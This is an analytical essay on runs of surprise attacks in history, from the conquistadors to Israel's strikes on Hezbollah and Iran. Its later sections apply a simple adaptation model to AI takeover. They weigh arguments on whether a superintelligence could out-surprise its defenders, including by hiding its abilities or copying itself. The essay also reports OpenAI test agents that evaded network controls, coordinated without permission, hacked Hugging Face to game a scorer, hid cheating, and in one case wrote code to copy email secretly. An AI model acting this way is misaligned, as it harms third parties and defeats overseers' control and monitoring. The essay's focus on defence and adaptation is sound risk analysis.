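In November 1519 Hernán Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (Aztec) empire, as a guest of its ruler, Moctezuma. He had a few hundred Spaniards and several thousand allies from Tlaxcala, a rival state. By his own account, he took Moctezuma prisoner about a week later and governed through him. The historian Matthew Restall doubts this and thinks Moctezuma stayed in control for months. Fighting broke out in May 1520, after a Spanish officer massacred nobles at a festival. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and on 30 June the Mexica drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés and tens of thousands of native allies took the city in August 1521, after a smallpox epidemic and a siege of more than two months.

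Thirteen years after Cortés arrived in Tenochtitlan, Francisco Pizarro invited the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, to meet him in the Peruvian town of Cajamarca. Pizarro had 168 men. Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, few of them armed, and left an army of tens of thousands camped outside. The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square, then charged out on horseback and fired their guns. They killed about 2,000 people, captured Atahualpa, and by their own account lost no men. The Inca army was intact, but Atahualpa ordered it not to attack while his subjects collected a ransom in gold and silver. The Spaniards took the ransom and executed him in July 1533.

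Atahualpa had no reason to expect the Spaniards to seize him. The Inca and Aztec empires had no regular contact, so the Incas had apparently heard nothing about Moctezuma. One of Atahualpa's envoys had visited the Spanish camp and, according to later accounts, reported that the strangers were ordinary men and few in number. This was true, but it made them look less dangerous than they were. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, but he may not have needed the example, because Spaniards had been seizing local rulers in the Caribbean since the 1490s.

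Pizarro's men even used their captive, the ruler Atahualpa, to trap others. In early 1533 Pizarro's brother Hernando persuaded Chalcuchima, one of Atahualpa's best generals, to visit the captive ruler at Cajamarca, and the Spaniards kept the general prisoner too. In 1537 another expedition captured a ruler of the Muisca, in what is now Colombia.

By then the Incas had begun to adapt. The Spaniards had made Manco Inca, a younger half-brother of Atahualpa, their puppet ruler in Cuzco and treated him brutally. In April 1536 he promised to fetch Hernando Pizarro a golden statue, left the city and came back with an army of perhaps 100,000 to besiege fewer than 200 Spaniards. His generals had learned to avoid horsemen on open ground. They ambushed relief columns in mountain gorges, rolling boulders onto them, and nearly wiped out several. Early in 1537, when Spanish cavalry attacked Manco's base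 at Ollantaytambo, he flooded the fields in front of it.

Manco's rising began about three and a half years after Cajamarca. It failed because his army could not take Cuzco or Lima, many of his soldiers had to go home to plant their fields, and the Spaniards had reinforcements and native allies. But the Spaniards could no longer control Peru by holding one man. Manco withdrew into the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where his successors held out until 1572.

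### Ten days against Hezbollah

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement allied with Iran, had been firing rockets at Israel since October 2023. In February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told his fighters to get rid of their mobile phones because Israel could track them. Many relied on pagers instead. Israeli intelligence had used front companies to sell Hezbollah pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries, and on 17 September 2024 it set off thousands of them. The next day it set off hand-held radios, some of which exploded at funerals for the first day's victims. According to the Lebanese authorities, the two attacks killed about 40 people, some of them civilians, and wounded more than 3,000.

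The radio attack comes close to refuting the strong form of the claim that surprise works only once. By the evening of 17 September Hezbollah knew that Israel had put bombs in its equipment, yet a closely related method still worked the next day. The organisation had less than a day to check its other devices, and giving them up would have cut off its fighters from one another. The radios wounded far fewer people than the pagers, but probably partly because there were fewer radios, so the difference is only weak evidence that Hezbollah had learned from the first attack.

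Israel struck again on 20 September, when an air strike killed Ibrahim Aqil, a senior commander, and other officers of Hezbollah's elite force while they were meeting in Beirut. On 23 September Israel bombed well over a thousand targets, killing about 500 people by Lebanese counts. On 27 September it killed Nasrallah in his underground headquarters. The first attacks probably helped the later ones, because leaders who no longer trusted their pagers and radios had more reason to meet in person.

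The press reported at the time that Israel had detonated the pagers earlier than planned because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. If so, the decision fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, since there is little reason to save a resource that may not last another week. The intelligence about where commanders met was more durable. Israel had been collecting it since its inconclusive 2006 war with Hezbollah.

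A ceasefire ended this round of fighting in November 2024. Hezbollah survived and joined the next war in 2026, and Israel then invaded Lebanon again, according to KSL's *Iran reopens Strait of Hormuz but says US must end naval blockade*.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran had ample opportunity to learn from these attacks. It was Hezbollah's main backer, and one of the pagers had wounded its ambassador in Beirut. Israel still surprised Iran on 13 June 2025. Iranian and American negotiators were due to discuss Iran's nuclear programme two days later, and Iranian leaders apparently expected no attack before then. In the first hours Israel killed the chief of staff, the head of the Revolutionary Guards (the regime's own military force) and the commander of the missile force.

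*The Israel–Iran War*, a study by the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, concludes that Iran's military command did not recover during the 12-day war, so Israel faced smaller missile salvos than it had expected. The study suggests that forces like the Guards are vulnerable because they prize loyalty and leave the same people in key posts for very long periods. It also warns that Israel might not find such good conditions again, because Iran could rebuild its air defences quickly or move its most important facilities 500–1,000 km further east.

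### Iran again in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel attacked Iran a second time, this time with the United States. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of its top commanders.

Iran had investigated its earlier defeat. *How the assault on Iran unfolded* (Halbfinger and Bergman, 2026) reports that Iranian officials had discovered how Israel located leaders deep underground in June: their bodyguards were carrying mobile phones. Yet on that Saturday morning, when much of the world was expecting an attack, senior officials met above ground at their last known address, and Khamenei was at his official residence.

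The attackers had also learned from June, when Israel decided not to try to kill Khamenei in its first strike and he disappeared before it had another chance. The planners concluded that they would have to kill senior officials in the first round. They prepared for months and waited for a meeting. According to Liptak, Treene and colleagues at CNN, Israeli and American intelligence agencies watched how Khamenei lived, whom he met and where he might hide. An unnamed source in Arab News' *CIA tracked Iranian leaders for months ahead of attacks* said the planners adjusted the timing of the strikes partly because of what the CIA had learned.

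The most obvious change was that Israel struck at about 9:40 in the morning, having begun its earlier campaigns against Iran at night. Ynetnews' *How Israel pulled off a second surprise against Iran* says Israeli intelligence believed that Tehran expected an overnight attack. Israeli ministers who knew of the plan were told not to buy food for the command bunkers before the weekend. When asked about the timing, officials truthfully answered that nothing would happen on Friday.

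The weapons were less new. One of the most important was the Black Sparrow, a ballistic missile that fighter jets can launch from outside the range of Iranian air defences. Israel had already used such missiles against Iran in 2024 and June 2025. In September 2025 it fired them at a meeting of Hamas leaders in Qatar, but failed to kill any senior official.

This is probably the best counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Israel opened two wars in less than nine months by killing Iran's leaders from the air, although Iran had studied the first attack. Mohammad Pakpour took command of the Revolutionary Guards in June 2025 after Israel killed his predecessor (Malay Mail, 2026), and Israel then killed him in the same way. Iran had found one leak, the bodyguards' phones, but the attackers evidently had others. Halbfinger and Bergman write that it remains unclear exactly how the attackers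 knew where everyone would be.

### Claims and confirmed facts

Most of the story of how the attackers achieved surprise comes from Israeli officials, who benefit from looking clever and making Iranian leaders distrust one another. The Israeli military claimed to have achieved "tactical surprise for the second time", according to Iran International's *Israel says months of planning led to surprise Iran strikes* (2026). Officials quoted by Ynetnews also called the surprise tactical rather than strategic. The distinction is sensible because people had been publicly discussing a possible war for months.

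Iran itself provided the best support for the claim. DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026) reports that state television confirmed Khamenei's death about 12 hours after the strike. According to Iran International's *Iran confirms two other top commanders killed in US-Israel strikes* (2026), state media said that Pakpour, the chief of staff, the defence minister and Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani had all died at a meeting of the Defence Council. They would hardly have met there if they had expected an attack that morning. The view that they expected one at night rests only on an Israeli assessment.

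Claims about military damage need more caution. *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026) reports that by 2 March Israel said it had targeted more than 150 ballistic missiles and over 200 air-defence systems, but these were not necessarily destroyed. Israel had boasted of destroying Iran's air defences in earlier rounds, and Iran had since restored some of them.

On 8 April the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Iran's missile programme "functionally destroyed". But the Eurasia Review opinion article *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* cites a BBC investigation from November that found construction at at least two major Iranian missile sites and twelve other bases. The construction shows that the damage was not final, but not how many missiles Iran can make.

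### What followed the second surprise

Iran began to retaliate within hours. By 2 March the Revolutionary Guards had announced their tenth wave of attacks, and Iran was also firing at American bases and the Arab states that hosted them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war* (2026), Iran fired about 700 ballistic missiles at Israel, about 10% of which got past the defences, and 23 civilians died. By Israeli counts, Iran had fired around 550 in the 12 days of June 2025. The lower daily rate against Israel in the second war suggests that the opening strikes and the hunt for launchers had some effect, although Iran was now firing at other targets too.

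The attackers were surprised too. Yaakov Katz, an Israeli analyst, told the Washington Examiner that Israel and the United States had not expected Iran to replace its missiles so quickly after June. Ryan Brobst, at an American research institute, thought the United States may have underestimated how easily Iran could hit American bases, radars and warships.

Iran's most effective response was to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil trade. Yeni Şafak's *Iranian commander says military plans to break US blockade under consideration* dates the closure to 2 March, though Iran began obstructing shipping on the first day of the war. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April. By then the war had killed thousands of people.

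Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Ghalibaf, said that after two wars his side did not trust the Americans, according to The American Conservative's *Ceasefire Day 5*. Both wars had begun while Iran was negotiating with the United States. Whether or not Washington intended it, the talks served as cover both times and made the next negotiations harder.

The United States blockaded Iran's ports on 13 April. It lifted the blockade on 18 June under an interim deal to end the war (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). The deal soon collapsed. In mid-July the United States restored the blockade after Iranian attacks on ships (Arab News, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships*, 2026). By November Iran's visible crude exports had fallen almost to zero, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor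 (*Iran says it will use all its tools to confront US*, 2026).

At the start of December neither side was close to a settlement. President Donald Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement, and Ghalibaf threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf unless the blockade ended. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that in November Gulf producers exported about 80% of their pre-war volume, roughly two-thirds of it through the strait in convoys under American protection. Iranian consumer prices were nearly 90% higher than a year before.

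Analysts disagree about who gained. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace, which looks doubtful after months of blockade. In October, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* called the American record "decidedly mixed". Iran had lost its navy and much of its missile force, but 21 American service members had died and the United States had used up interceptors it needed elsewhere. The surprise attack killed Iran's head of state within minutes, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him and the government stayed in power.

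A third surprise is possible. According to UNN's *Iran refuses to make concessions regarding the Strait of Hormuz*, Trump said in early December that new Israeli strikes "would certainly make sense" once Israel had formed its next government. The Associated Press had reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu came close to ordering strikes but gave up because he lacked American support. His office denied the report.

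### What kept the runs going

The table lists the opponent that suffered the most surprises in each run, with Israel's two opponents on separate rows.

| Attacker | Opponent and number of surprises | Time between surprises | What the attacker changed | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1940–41 | Britain, 3 | 1 and 10 months | Place and method | The Soviet Union survived the first attack |
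| Napoleon, 1796–1809 | Austria, 3 | 4 and 5 years | Place | Enemy reforms and French losses |
| Spain, 1519–36 | Mexica and Incas, 1 each | 13 years | Very little | Manco Inca's rising |
| Israel, 2024 | Hezbollah, about 5 | 1 to 4 days | Device, then target | Ceasefire |
| Israel, 2025–26 | Iran, 2 | 8 months | Time of day, American role | Undecided in December 2026 |

Germany and Spain were able to repeat their surprises mostly because they kept attacking new victims, as Japan did in its offensive of 1941–42. When the victims could not communicate with each other, the attacker could reuse the same method. The Spaniards are the clearest case, because they could send news between Mexico and Peru by sea, while their victims had no such link.

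Better communication between victims does not always help. Iran knew in detail what had happened to Hezbollah, and Stalin knew what had happened to France. Each could assume that the earlier victim had been weaker or more careless. Iran's own experience in June 2025 should have been harder to dismiss, but Iran seems to have drawn a lesson only about phones.

Lasting access to information was probably Israel's most important advantage. Unlike the pagers, it could be used repeatedly, because a leader's death does not show who or what gave away his location. Ukraine had no similar advantage after Operation Spiderweb, because the hidden drones that made the operation possible were gone after one day.

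The time between blows also seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. Hezbollah suffered five blows in ten days, too little time to replace its communications or many of its commanders. Iran had eight months, and used them to build missiles that it later fired at Israel for weeks. But Iran is also far larger than Hezbollah and further from Israel, so it would probably have fought for longer anyway. Napoleon's campaigns show that an attacker can succeed even with years between surprises if the victim wastes that time.

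### Runs that nobody remembers

People remember these runs because they succeeded. Suppose 100 commanders each attempt four surprises, and every attempt has a 60% chance of success. About 13 of them will succeed all four times by luck alone. Historians will write about those 13, and readers will look for what made them succeed. If it was only luck, their fifth attempt will still have a 60% chance of success.

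Hernando de Soto's last expedition shows that seizing a ruler by surprise could fail. He had taken part in the attack at Cajamarca and gone home rich. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men and used the same method, seizing one chief after another to make their people provide food and porters. In October 1540 a chief he was holding, Tascalusa, led him into the fortified town of Mabila, in what is now Alabama, where warriors were hiding in the houses. The Spaniards burned the town and killed a great many people, but lost at least 20 men and most of their baggage. De Soto died in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico empty-handed the following year.

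The choice of dates can also create a run. Napoleon's run looks less impressive if it includes his 1798 expedition to Egypt. He slipped past the British fleet and took the country by surprise, but the British then destroyed his ships and stranded his army. Israel's run looks better without the failed strike in Qatar, which came between its two successful attacks on Iran.

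## Could a far superior planner surprise its opponents faster than they adapt?

So far, people have planned every series of surprise attacks, and other people have tried to guess the next one. A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including strategy. None exists yet. If one turned against people, it might invent new methods faster than they could counter the old ones, or it might run into the same limits as Napoleon and the German army. Nobody can test this directly, so the dispute rests on arguments, historical analogies and a few incidents in 2026 involving much weaker systems.

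### The case for doubt

After a superintelligence's first large attack, its victims would learn that they had a dangerous opponent, as well as how to counter one of its methods. They could then take broad measures that don't require predicting its next move, such as disconnecting networks, guarding laboratories and switching off the computers that AI systems run on. France had no comparable way to disable the German army in 1940.

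A new method also has to work in the real world, where its inventor can't practise in private. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try a different move, but nobody can reset the real world this way, as the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). An AI system with a new weapon would have to test it where people might notice, or risk hidden faults like those in the American navy's torpedo exploder.

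Barak and Edelman argue mainly that a superintelligence would face people aided by AI systems that write software or look for security flaws. These systems need only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, whose results people can judge on their own merits. Taking over the world would require a long-term strategy that unfolds over years and involves many people. Barak and Edelman accept that an AI system might be able to plan this way, but doubt that it would have much advantage over people with good short-term systems.

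Barak and Edelman's reason is that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. In weather forecasting, complex computer models clearly beat simple rules over a few days, but further ahead they do little better than the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman think politics and business are similarly chaotic, so a plan with many branches would soon go wrong. They also cite Swedish army tests on which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, lower than doctors at 1.2. They argue that company heads would come from the top 0.1% if processing information quickly were the key to leadership.

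The test scores are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range, because they compare people who differ only modestly. The point about chaos is stronger, but it applies less to a surprise attack, whose planner has to predict the victim's behaviour for hours or days rather than years and can revise the plan as events unfold. A commenter on the essay also objected that an AI system needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while the essay's case depends on there being no such strategy.

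Part of the essay is also out of date. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They expected it to struggle with long tasks, because a system rewarded only at the end rarely finds out which steps helped. By 2026 OpenAI was using it to train agents that worked on projects for several days, though that is still far shorter than a strategy lasting years.

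Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has over people, money and machines. They expect organisations to hand over such power slowly, and mostly to systems that have proved reliable in less important jobs. On this view, even a brilliant planner would start with few means of attack. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

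### The case for concern

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, even though nobody can say how. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some of the worst surprises to come from subjects that people understand poorly, where a more intelligent opponent has the most left to discover.

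A superintelligence might devise new surprises faster than its opponents could adapt to them. The Soviet army needed about two years to counter blitzkrieg. An AI system that thought much faster than people and ran as thousands of copies might design many new methods in that time. It might also foresee each countermeasure and plan the next attack around it, as the Allies did when they landed on open beaches after Germany had fortified the ports.

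Victims can't counter an attack they don't understand. German submarine commanders blamed their losses on their own radar-warning receivers while the Allies were reading their messages. If a superintelligence used science that people had not yet discovered, its victims might take years to work out how they had been attacked. It might also attack so many places at once that the war would end before anyone had time to learn from the attacks.

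A patient planner that expected to be stronger next year would also have a reason to look harmless until then, so people would have no small attacks to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that humanity can't learn from its first failure to control a superintelligence if that failure kills everyone.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an attacker needs a far smaller advantage than this. Besides the conquests of Mexico and Peru, he cited Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years up to 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced much richer states, some with more cannon than he had. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology and much more experience of such ventures, which made them better at strategy and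 diplomacy. He concludes that an AI system only modestly better than its rivals might sometimes take over too.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he was arguing against a simplistic model of military takeover in which an attacker needs more power than the rest of the world combined. In Cortés's final assault on Tenochtitlan, his local allies outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to one. An AI system might likewise win by advising one group of people against another, and end up in charge of both.

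Critics of the essay replied that European diseases did more than cunning to defeat the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo points out that disease was not a factor in Albuquerque's success, but Albuquerque's ships gave him an advantage at sea that his enemies could not match on land. Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures. Hernando de Soto's disastrous expedition to Florida suggests otherwise, as does another Spanish expedition that landed about 300 men there in 1528 and had four known survivors. The conquests show that a small force can defeat a much larger one, but they do not show how often this happens.

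The Incas also knew nothing about the Spaniards' earlier conquests, whereas people have been writing about hostile AI for decades. This gives people today an advantage, though perhaps a small one. Iran had studied Israel's first attack on Iranian leaders in detail, but the second attack still killed them.

### A simple model

A short calculation helps to show which disagreements matter most. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a planner's first surprise succeeds with probability p, and each use cuts the chance of success by a fraction λ. Even if the planner never stops attacking, its expected number of successes is at most

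p + p(1 − λ) + p(1 − λ)² + … = p/λ

With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, the chance of success falls from 90% to 72%, 58% and 46% over the first four attempts. The planner can expect about 3 successes from its first five attempts, 4 from its first ten, and no more than 4.5 however many it makes. If each success removes a fifth of the victim's remaining strength and the victim rebuilds nothing, 4.5 successes leave it with about 37% of its original strength. The table varies the two assumptions about the planner.

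| Chance of first success (p) | Fall in chance per use (λ) | Expected successes | Victim's strength left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 67% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 37% |
| 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 2% |

Making the first attack almost certain to succeed adds less than half a success, while reducing λ from 20% to 5% quadruples the total number of successes. In this model, a superior planner therefore gains much more by making it hard for opponents to learn about the next attack from the last one than by perfecting each attack.

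The victim's ability to rebuild matters too. If it recovers half of each loss before the next attack, 4.5 successes leave it with 62% of its strength instead of 37%.

The model is based on the number of attacks, not the days between them, but speed changes the result. If the victim needs 60 days to introduce any countermeasure and the planner attacks every ten days, the first six attacks each have the original 90% chance of success. A planner that launches five separate attacks at the same moment can expect 4.5 successes, as many as it could expect from an endless series against a victim that learns. But simultaneous attacks take more preparation, and one leak may expose them all.

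The calculation changes again if a single failure ends the run, for example because people discover the AI system and switch it off. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, the probability of ten successes in a row is 35%. Raising the chance to 99% raises that probability to 90%, so a small improvement in reliability matters a lot. But the planner also has to stop its victims from learning. If the chance starts at 99% and each use lowers it by one-hundredth of its current value, the probability of ten in a row falls from 90% to 58%.

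### What each side disputes

The two sides disagree most directly about λ. Doubters expect it to be high because broad defences also work against methods nobody has used yet. Barak and Edelman suggest, for example, that AI could help people produce far more software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would block whole classes of attack. Those who are concerned expect λ to be close to zero because a superintelligence could switch to a method unrelated to the one it used before.

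The wars in earlier sections support the doubters only for methods the victim could observe and understand. Israel's intelligence on Iran's leaders seems to have lost little value between its two wars, and the Allies read German codes for years. The mathematical limit on what a secret can add in a long contest doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies to one fixed secret and a superintelligence might keep producing new ones.

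They also disagree about whether a superintelligence could continue after one failed attack. Doubters note that people own the computers it runs on and can shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to copy itself onto other computers before it did anything alarming, so a failed attack might do it little harm.

The most important dispute is whether the planner needs more than one surprise. If a single attack could destroy 95% of people's ability to resist, λ and the adaptation time would be irrelevant, and only the chance that the first attack works would matter. Denmark surrendered within hours in 1940, but no surprise attack in the earlier sections disabled a large country in one blow. Such an attack would have to reach people on every continent without a full-scale test, so it is reasonable to think its chance of success is low. But the Soviet and American recoveries aren't evidence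 for that view, because those countries had time and territory that a decisive attack would not leave.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, worked together without permission and broke into other companies' systems.

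Smaller breaches had begun weeks earlier, on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity at the time, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise what it meant. They closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had found new routes.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, then turned to OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a group of research computers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and traced the attack to its agents the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found this out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

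OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt says the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

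### The second escape and later disclosures

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, isolated its test systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. On 20 September an agent got past its network limits again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the earlier improvements had not been enough. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

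California sued OpenAI in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. No court has yet tested the claims. The table compares the September escape with the earlier ones.

| Agents got past the controls | OpenAI's security response | Delay |
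|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 5 July | 40 days |
| 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| 20 September | The same day | About 2 hours |

The table includes only escapes that OpenAI has described in detail, so the apparent trend of rapid learning may be misleading. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported in October that the company had rated two of the newly disclosed incidents critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were successful attacks. If the escapes that take longest to discover have yet to be found, the improvement is smaller than it seems.

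OpenAI also used AI defensively. Before resuming training on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents found several unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data-compression tool, which OpenAI fixed. In a statement reprinted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a more capable agent could do.

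METR and Redwood separately found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this. Weaknesses in monitoring are especially serious because a defender can't adapt to an attack it doesn't detect.

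### Why these agents are weak evidence about a superintelligence

The incidents might seem to show that AI systems already surprise people faster than people adapt. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within three days of the first repairs, and another agent escaped two months after the company had begun a much larger effort. In terms of the model, closing the known routes in July hardly lowered the agents' chance of success.

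But their opponent was poorly prepared. OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards it uses for its customers. It later found that adding some of these made the agents over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure in the same test. It also says the monitoring it had by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. It had also improved the monitors by studying this incident, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

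The agents also did not behave like one far superior planner. They got in one another's way and accepted instructions from other agents without checking them. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. Much of their activity came from being stuck on test problems. About 93% of the problems they discussed during the attack were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

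Greenblatt reports attempts to hide cheating from the scorer, but the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI has since disclosed a more worrying case, described in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI is unsure why it wrote them.

None of this is reassuring about a superintelligence, which would presumably avoid these mistakes and not leave its messages where investigators could read them. OpenAI could also end the July attack by stopping the tests on its own computers, but that would not work against a system with copies elsewhere.

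The incidents are better evidence about the defenders. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, including the one in late May, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Governments have failed in the same way before many surprise attacks. If AI companies remain this slow to recognise a warning, even a moderately superior planner could attack several times before they responded.

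IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) quotes a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei knows the technology well, but his warning is a forecast rather than a test result, and it assumes that defences will not improve as fast as the agents.

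### Proposals to speed adaptation

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controls on developers will work less well as more people gain access to a given AI capability. They therefore want society to prepare for harmful uses that those controls fail to prevent. They group measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. For attacks on a hospital's computers, these could include punishing attackers, fixing software flaws and keeping backups that the hospital can quickly restore.

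Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants governments to use what she calls adaptation buffers (*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, 2025). An adaptation buffer is the time between a leading company first showing that AI can do something dangerous and many others being able to do it too. Copying the capability is usually difficult and expensive at first, and governments and companies can use that time to strengthen whatever it threatens.

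Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in Project Glasswing, but patching has been slow, which suggests that a buffer may be too short. In August, OpenAI wrote that other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A buffer also depends on somebody noticing the new capability and announcing it. This is a reasonable assumption when the danger is criminals copying a company's model, but much less safe if the AI system itself is the opponent and has a reason to hide what it can do.

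Companies can shorten their response times. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The two-hour delay alleged in September suggests that such a rule can be hard to follow. OpenAI wants to eventually have systems that shut down dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

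Automatic shutdown would make false alarms more damaging, and there have already been false alarms about AI. When computer failures hit Microsoft, an airline and the American aviation authority in November 2026, the secretary of homeland security repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators and the companies found ordinary faults, including a problem during a router installation. If people shut down important services after every such rumour, they will soon be reluctant to do it again.

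Another way to gain time is to develop AI more slowly, as Amodei proposed in September. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures based on fear of a superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. *AI is not normal technology* rejects their view of AI but also warns that defenders who slow down might fall behind adversaries who don't. A slowdown helps adaptation only if attackers slow down too, or if defenders use the time to repair more than they would have otherwise.

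Judging by the simple model, limiting the damage from each attack is safer to rely on than learning faster. Against a series of attacks with p = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, learning twice as much from each one leaves the victim with about 61% of its strength instead of 37%, and halving the damage from each success leaves about 62%. Against five simultaneous attacks, faster learning doesn't help at all, but halving the damage still leaves about 62%. Backups, spare equipment and essential services that can run without the internet are therefore useful even if a superior planner strikes faster than anyone can adapt. They would not save a victim from a single attack that destroyed nearly everything, so people would have to prevent that attack.
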